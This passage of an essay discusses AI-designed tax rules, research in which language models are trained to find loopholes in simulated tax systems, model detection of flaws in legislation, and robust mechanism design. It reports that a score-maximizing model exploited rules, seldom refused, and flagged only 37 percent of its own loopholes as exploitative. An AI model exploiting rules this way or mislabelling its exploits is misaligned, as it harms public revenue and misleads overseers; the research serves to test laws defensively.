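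The patches did help, though. In four of the five systems, scores peaked early and then declined, and no plan in the final round complied with all the accumulated patches. A tax authority would care more about how much money the remaining loopholes cost than about how many there were. By that measure the patching was working, although it made the rulebook much longer.

Other safeguards helped little. The researchers tried 13 changes to the training process on three of the rule systems. In the profit-shifting system, the model rediscovered 80 percent of the fixes without safeguards and between 60 and 100 percent with them, a variation that looks largely like chance. Models often refused when asked outright for loopholes, but almost never when asked to maximize a score. When the trained model reviewed its own loopholes, it flagged only 37 percent as exploitative. Refusals would also be an odd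 defence against tax avoidance, since it is legal and accountants sell advice on it.

The study's main limitation is that a language model both ran the simulated world and judged the results. The judge agreed with people on 93 of 100 pairs of plans and fixes. In a sample of the simulator's readings of which actions a plan involved, human reviewers accepted about 90 percent. But the judge could be generous to broad plans. It gave one airline plan that listed several tricks credit for nine of the ten historical fixes. The simulated rules also leave out courts, auditors, and the time and money it takes to carry out a plan. Liu and colleagues say their results are evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of economic damage.

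### Flaws in drafts and in real law

A government that wants to test its own drafts needs a program that can spot flaws in long legal texts. To test whether AI models can do this, Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, had lawyers plant flaws in existing legislation. In one case, small changes to definitions made legal some conduct that the law had banned. Sadler and Sherburn gave six models the original and altered versions and asked them to review the changes as if they worked for Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the country's federal laws. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding 10 percent of the flaws. o3 found 6.7 percent and Claude Opus 4 found 2.2 percent.

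The margins of error were larger than the scores for most of the models. No lawyers took the test, so its difficulty is hard to judge. Models also got no credit for finding a real flaw other than the planted one. Even so, a drafting office that had relied on these models in mid-2025 would have missed most of the planted flaws.

By late 2026 language models were finding flaws in laws in force. Ringe and Folkerts (2026), in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, used them to search German regulations. The German constitution requires every regulation to cite the statute that authorizes it, and any part that the cited provisions don't cover is void. In July 2026 the German government amended its regulation on occupational diseases to keep an expert council's working papers confidential. The amendment cites subsection 1 of the relevant section of the social code, but the power to regulate how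 the council works is in subsection 1a. If Ringe and Folkerts are right, the confidentiality rule is void. They report finding many such errors, all previously unrecorded as far as they know, and published only those they thought would cause no serious harm.

These cases don't concern tax, but German tax regulations have to meet the same requirement. Checking a citation is easier than designing a tax shelter, but a taxpayer who shows that a regulation is void doesn't need a shelter. The IRS's listing of the American land deals had already failed over a procedural error. In *AIs Hacking the Law*, Schneier (2026) says the German work is at an early stage but thinks AI will certainly come to exploit the law this way.

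### Who gains more from the search

Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the same training method to test a bill before it takes effect, with experts checking every reported loophole. Fratrič and colleagues want public bodies to run such tests on every new law and publish the results. Ringe and Folkerts are more worried. They think cheap legal reasoning could endanger today's legal systems unless lawmakers test their work much more thoroughly, perhaps with AI.

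Governments have advantages over taxpayers. They decide when a draft becomes public, so they can spend months searching it for loopholes before any taxpayer sees it. They can choose broad standards over precise thresholds, require people to disclose new arrangements, or allow a tax break only to those who apply in advance. They can change the rules, and Britain often applies anti-avoidance measures from the day a minister announces them. A tax authority also sees everyone's returns, while an adviser sees only its clients' returns. The authority could count how often low-taxed companies rely on each provision, as Fratrič and colleagues did with simulated companies, and investigate any provision that appears unusually often.

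Taxpayers can adopt AI faster than governments. A company can use a new model the week it comes out, while a ministry first has to buy it, approve it and train its staff. Companies can also study a bill while parliament debates it in public and plan their response in private, long before the tax authority learns what they have done. Even if a law passed every test when it was enacted, taxpayers will be able to search it for loopholes with stronger models each year until someone amends it.

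People often say that a taxpayer needs to find only one loophole, while the government has to close them all. Suppose a draft tax of 25 percent contains 20 loopholes, which cost taxpayers from 1 cent to 20 cents for each dollar sheltered. The government tests the draft and closes 18 of them, more or less at random. The cheaper of the two that remain will cost 7 cents on average. Taxpayers would then pay 7 cents instead of 1 to avoid 25 cents of tax, so all of them would still have a good reason to do it. Closing 90 percent of the loopholes may therefore save much less than 90 percent of the lost revenue. It would save more if the remaining loopholes suited only a few taxpayers, or if the government closed the cheapest ones first.

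Exploiting a tax loophole takes longer than exploiting a flaw in a computer system. An intruder can copy the data the night they find the flaw, but a taxpayer has to use the loophole on a return, which the IRS generally has three years to challenge, with interest and sometimes penalties. Courts can also reject the scheme under an anti-avoidance standard, but only case by case, and HMRC, the UK tax authority, already had a long backlog when people still had to write the schemes and legal arguments themselves.

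The first large effect of AI may come from loopholes that specialists already know. A scheme that saves 20 cents on each dollar sheltered and costs $200,000 in advice is worthwhile only for people with more than $1 million to shelter. If AI cut the cost to $2,000, it would be worthwhile for anyone with more than $10,000. The real cost would not fall that far, because taxpayers would still need companies, bank accounts and perhaps a professional's signature. But taxpayers' responses could still grow while the rules stayed the same, as they did with the Earned Income Tax Credit. An elasticity estimated when good advice was expensive would then be too low.

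Researchers who discover a loophole also have to decide whom to tell, because publishing it alerts lawmakers and taxpayers at the same time. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their strategies to IRS researchers but released only five to the public. Liu and colleagues withheld detailed plans that people could use against current rules. An adviser who finds a loophole has a reason to keep it secret, because it is worth more if the government never learns of it.

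Some governments are better prepared than others to run their own search for loopholes. The TUM Legal Tech Group at the Technical University of Munich is working on AI-supported drafting of German tax law and collaborates with federal and state ministries. A country with a small finance ministry may have nobody to do this, yet the multinationals operating there can use the same models. Such a country could copy a tested rule from elsewhere, but the test would have covered how the rule works with the other country's laws and treaties, not its own.

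## What should be required of a mechanism designed by AI before people are subject to it?

A finance ministry can test a rule only against responses that a person has thought of or a program has generated. Some rules need less testing than others because they degrade less when people have options the planner doesn't know about. Economists have studied such rules mostly in auctions and pay contracts, where the mathematics is simpler than in tax.

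### Planners who know too little

*Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll 2018), a survey of this research, describes an auction that is optimal in theory. In a dollar version of the example, two buyers each know what an object is worth to them, between $0 and $100. Half the time their values are identical, and otherwise they are unrelated. The seller sells to the higher bidder at the price that buyer bid, and requires both buyers to accept a side bet in which each pays $100 if the bids differ and receives $100 if they match. Honest bidders win the bet half the time, so it costs them nothing on average, while a buyer who bids less than the true value is almost certain to lose it. Everyone therefore bids honestly, and the seller collects the full value of the object, the most any auction could raise.

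If the values match only 40 percent of the time, honest bidders lose $20 on average and stay away, so the seller earns nothing. Economists worked out such auctions to show what can go wrong when a model assumes too much knowledge, not to recommend them.

Many economists conclude that a practical mechanism should not depend on fine details such as exact probabilities. They call this the Wilson doctrine, after the economist Robert Wilson, though in 1987 Wilson made a narrower point, that analysts should not rely too heavily on assumptions about what players in a game know about one another.

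*Robust mechanism design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) asks which mechanisms work whatever people believe about each other. A rule under which honest reporting is best no matter what others do is a safe choice, but it isn't always necessary. In an example that Carroll adapts from Bergemann and Morris, no rule of that kind gives the planner an acceptable outcome in every case. But the planner can always get an acceptable outcome by letting one person choose a pair of outcomes and another person pick from the pair. The first person uses their own beliefs about the second, so the planner doesn't need to know those beliefs.

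### Why a fixed share is hard to game

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studies an employer who knows only some of the things a worker can do. The employer judges each pay contract by the lowest profit it could yield, whatever else the worker can do. Carroll proves that the best contract by this standard is linear, meaning that it pays the worker a fixed share of output.

Suppose a company hires a sales agent and knows one way the agent can work. This work takes effort that the agent would need $200 a month to make up for, and it brings in sales of $1,200 or $2,400 with equal probability, an average of $1,800. The table compares four contracts.

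| Contract | Company keeps, on average, if the known method is the only one | Least the company can keep, on average, whatever else the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| $200 if sales reach $1,200 | $1,600 | $0 |
| $600 if sales reach $1,200 | $1,200 | $400 |
| Half of sales | $900 | $700 |
| One third of sales | $1,200 | $800 |

With a one-third share, the agent earns $600 from the known method, or $400 after allowing for the effort. The agent will prefer another method only if it pays at least $400 on average. The company keeps twice what it pays the agent, so it keeps at least $800 on average.

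The $600 bonus gives the agent the same $400, but it no longer ties the company's income to the agent's. The agent might have a cousin who will order exactly $1,200 of goods in slightly more than two months out of three. Relying on the cousin would bring the agent just over $400 a month on average without any effort, so the agent would stop working, and the company would keep about $400. Under the one-third share, the cousin's orders would pay the agent only about $267 a month, so the agent would keep working.

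Carroll's proof turns any such contract into a better linear one. An agent who mixes months of no sales with months of exactly $1,200 receives half of average sales, and this mixture is the worst case for the company. If the company replaces the bonus with a half share of sales, it pays at least as much as the bonus did at every level of sales. The known method then earns the agent $700 after its cost, and because the two sides split sales equally, the company is also sure of $700. Carroll's formula for the best share is √(c/y), where c is the cost of the known method and y is its average output. With a cost of $200 and an average output of $1,800, the best share is one third.

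A flat tax is a linear contract between a government and a taxpayer. Suppose the work the government expects someone to do leaves them $30,000 a year after a 40 percent tax and allowing for effort. Any unforeseen way of earning that they prefer must leave them at least $30,000 after tax, so the government collects at least $20,000. A threshold breaks this link between the taxpayer's gain and the government's revenue, because a taxpayer near it can gain more than the government does, or gain at its expense. The size of the jump matters more than the number of brackets, since a schedule with many small steps is close to a smooth curve. People can still game a smooth curve by moving income between years or relatives.

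Carroll's result does not show that a flat tax is safe or best. The guarantee holds only if the government sees the income. Carroll excludes cases where the agent might take the output for personal use, and a taxpayer who hides or relabels income does something very similar. A flat 40 percent tax collects nothing from income that an owner has relabelled as exempt. Carroll's employer also cares only about money, while many governments want to take a larger share from the rich. In one extension of the model, where the employer knows that steady output costs more to produce than erratic output, the best contract is a curve rather than a straight line.

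*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the employer can do better still by offering a linear contract with the worker's share drawn at random from a range. The gain can be arbitrarily large, but it disappears if the worker's options can depend on the share that was drawn. Tax advisers design schemes after they have read the law, so a randomly chosen tax rate would give little protection against them.

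### Searching for profitable lies

Carroll's proof covers every possible option at once, but only in a simple setting. For more complicated mechanisms, designers use computers to search for ways to exploit them.

In a sealed-bid auction where winners pay what they bid, a buyer who values a painting at $100 and faces a rival bid of $60 gains nothing by bidding $100. Bidding $61 would gain $39. Economists call the $39 the buyer's regret, meaning the most they could gain by lying while everyone else's bids stay the same. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, the buyer pays $60 either way and the regret is zero. An auction in which regret is always zero is strategyproof. In symbols, a bidder whose true value is v has

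regret = max over v′ of [u(v; v′, other bids) − u(v; v, other bids)]

where u(v; b, other bids) is what the bidder gains by bidding b.

Roger Myerson worked out the revenue-maximizing auction for one item in 1981, but economists had no general solution even for two bidders and two items. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network called RegretNet to find good auctions. It uses the bids to set each bidder's price and chance of winning each item. During training, a search looks for the most profitable lie each bidder could tell, and the program then adjusts the network to raise revenue and reduce the gain from those lies. RegretNet rediscovered essentially all the known multi-item solutions and found auctions for up to five bidders and ten items.

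Its regret figure can be too low, because the search starts from some false bids, improves them step by step, and can stop at one that gains the bidder little when a much better one exists. In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the network entirely from straight-line pieces so that an optimization program could find the most profitable false bid for a given set of bids. The step-by-step search had typically found only 60 to 80 percent of the true regret. Most of the true figures were still under 1 percent of the most a bidder could gain, but a few were about 5 percent. With one bidder and two items, where economists know the best strategyproof auction, the learned auctions raised more money than that auction does, which is possible only if they aren't fully strategyproof.

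Later networks had worse problems. You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, searched again with better starting points. These are the results for three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1 to a bidder:

| Network | Regret in the original test | Regret in the new test | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
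| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretFormer seemed the best of the three auctions, but its true regret was about 70 times the original figure. Its extra revenue probably came from assuming that bidders would be honest when they had good reason to lie. The original test of RegretFormer started its search from a single false bid, while RegretNet's started from 1,000. For ALGnet with five bidders, a 217-hour search found about 35 times as much regret as a 3-hour search. The new method got the same answer as the long search in 1.2 hours by first finding the best lie about each item separately.

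Exact checks are improving too. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) reports learned auctions that passed a complete check for strategyproofness. Ten of the checks took between 21 and 100 minutes.

Even an exact check covers only false bids. Bidders can also agree to bid low, or resell the items afterwards. According to Carroll's survey, bidders who know each other's values and can trade freely in effect become a single buyer. A tax version of the check could prove that nobody gains by misreporting income under the rules as written, but it would miss the taxpayer who sets up a company, as the AI Economist's planner did with its fixed list of actions.

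### Before the rule takes effect

The planner should publish how much revenue the rule would raise under each response that the evidence allows, next to the same figures for the current rule. In the invented country with three possible elasticities, the 80 percent tax rate was best under one of them and raised a third less than the existing tax under another. Legislators might accept that risk, but they should know about it. The range of responses considered should be wider for a large reform than for a small one, since people ignore small changes.

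A mechanism also needs to be tested against small errors in its assumptions. Carroll's survey gives the example of a seller who expects buyers to value a product at $1, $2 or $3, with equal probability. The best price is $2, which earns $1.33 per buyer on average. If the middle group values the product at $1.99, the seller earns only $0.67. A price of $1.90 would have earned $1.27 either way. Revenue from a tax usually changes slowly near its peak, but an optimizer that can place thresholds anywhere will tend to put them right at the edge of a group of taxpayers, where a tiny error loses a lot of revenue.

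People outside the design team should then try to beat the rule, without being limited to the simulator's actions. Tax advisers, who know how clients behave, should work alongside AI models. A list of past loopholes is not enough. In the simulated rule systems that Liu and colleagues based on real regulations, 12.8 percent of the distinct strategies their trained model found matched none of the historical fixes. Some of those were probably mistakes, but others could be loopholes that nobody had closed. Their simulator also scored only a fixed list of actions, so even an inventive plan could earn only what those actions allowed.

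The testers should report how thoroughly they searched, because a weak search can find nothing even when the rule has loopholes. One way to measure this is to plant loopholes in the draft before testing. If the testers find eight of ten planted loopholes and twelve real ones, there were probably about fifteen real ones, and three remain. This estimate is too low if the real loopholes are harder to find than the planted ones.

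The schedule should have no notches, which are points where earning another dollar leaves a person with less, unless the planner can justify each one. A computer can find every notch by calculating what a person keeps at each income. The calculation has to include other taxes and benefits, since two rules that are smooth on their own can together create a notch where a benefit ends. If a threshold is unavoidable, the rule can phase in above it. For example, a minimum tax on large companies could start at zero at €750 million of revenue and reach its full rate at €1 billion.

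### While people learn the rule

A new rule should first apply to a randomly chosen part of the population. A lottery among regions would give a fairer comparison than researchers had for Kansas or for Britain's 50 percent rate. Planners should treat the avoidance they measure as a minimum, because a small trial won't attract the schemes that advisers would build for a whole country. They should announce the chosen regions shortly before the start, or people there will move income out of the trial.

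The first year is a poor time to judge a tax, as Britain's 50 percent rate showed, and people can keep learning how to respond for much longer. Bunching under the Earned Income Tax Credit spread over more than a decade. The law that introduces a rule should therefore set evaluation dates, about three years and ten years later. Between those dates, officials should audit a random sample of returns, since unaudited returns increasingly show what people have learned to report.

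The law should also state the rule's purpose in words, so that a court can strike down arrangements that defeat that purpose, as courts can under a general anti-avoidance rule. This takes more thought when AI designs the rule, because the objective it optimized may not help a court. Zheng and colleagues' planner, for example, maximized equality multiplied by productivity, which a judge could not use to decide whether a partnership deal is abusive.

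Finally, the planner should not re-optimize the rule every time new data arrive, because each new version shifts the data again, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note. If people make half of their remaining adjustment each year, the data reflect only 50 percent of the response after one year, but almost 88 percent after three. Three years would then be a reasonable minimum between rate changes. Officials should still be able to close a loophole at once, because waiting gives more people time to use it. The planner can re-optimize in a simulator at any time, as long as the results don't automatically become law.

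### What governments ask for now

The AI tax planners in published research, such as those of Zheng, Karten and their colleagues, have set taxes only for simulated workers and for people playing games. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a finance ministry had used one, because a tax schedule looks the same in a statute whoever calculated it. A government that uses one should disclose it, so that people know to ask for the tests.

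Official rules on AI mostly concern systems that make decisions about individuals. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess a system's impact and test it for unintended bias before using it. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that judge eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk and requires them to be accurate, robust and subject to human oversight. Both would probably cover a program that decides whether a family gets a benefit, but not one that recommends the benefit's withdrawal rate to a minister, if officials then apply that rate by hand. A badly chosen rate would still affect every family that claims the benefit.

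The British government's Aqua Book, which gives guidance on ordinary policy models, comes closer. It asks officials to check models in proportion to the risks and to explain the models' uncertainty to ministers. This covers the range of responses, and arguably the small errors too, but it doesn't require anyone to hire people to attack the policy.

### The price of these requirements

Robust rules give up some performance when the model is right. In the sales example, a company certain that the agent had only the known method could pay $200 and keep $1,600. The one-third share leaves it with $1,200, so protection costs $400 a month, which is a lot if surprises are rare. The loss is smaller for tax, at least for the rate itself. In the invented country, the cautious 67 percent rate raised fairly close to the maximum revenue whichever of the three elasticities was true.

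Simple rules can also be unfair. A flat tax with no deductions treats a healthy person and someone with large medical bills alike if they have the same income. A good optimizer could take those bills into account, and it seems wrong to forbid this just because some people will inflate them. But complicated rules are unfair too, because they favour people who can afford advice. Curry and colleagues mention Boston's old system for assigning school places, under which some parents gained by misstating their preferences while others reported theirs honestly. The city replaced it with a strategyproof system, partly for that reason. Extra detail is therefore easiest to defend when it depends on facts that people can't easily change or that someone else, such as a hospital, reports.

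Staged introduction is unfair in its own way, because a lottery makes people with the same income pay different amounts for a few years. Some constitutions require uniform taxes and may not allow it. Trials and emergency fixes also leave businesses unsure what they will owe, and a firm that expects the rules to change may put off an investment that the tax was meant to encourage. Fixed review dates reduce this uncertainty but can't remove it, because a government can always break a promise to leave its rates alone.

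The hardest objection to answer is that human-made rules rarely pass these tests. The window tax had notches, the Treasury's forecast for the 50 percent rate left out timing, and Kansas exempted business income for the whole state at once. If governments require AI-designed rules to pass eight tests but require none of a minister's idea, they will keep worse rules.

However, the AI's rule may need harder testing because the more thoroughly a planner searches, the more likely it is to choose a rule that the model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 tax schedules are equally good, and a model's forecasts for them have independent errors of about 5 percent. The schedule with the highest forecast will look about 16 percent better than it is. If a committee uses the same model to compare only five schedules, the overestimate will be about 6 percent. RegretFormer's high revenue looks like an example of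 this problem, which can affect any large search, whether a program or a team of economists runs it. A minister's untested idea doesn't have this problem but may have many others, and a tax that will cost millions of people money deserves most of these tests no matter who designed it.
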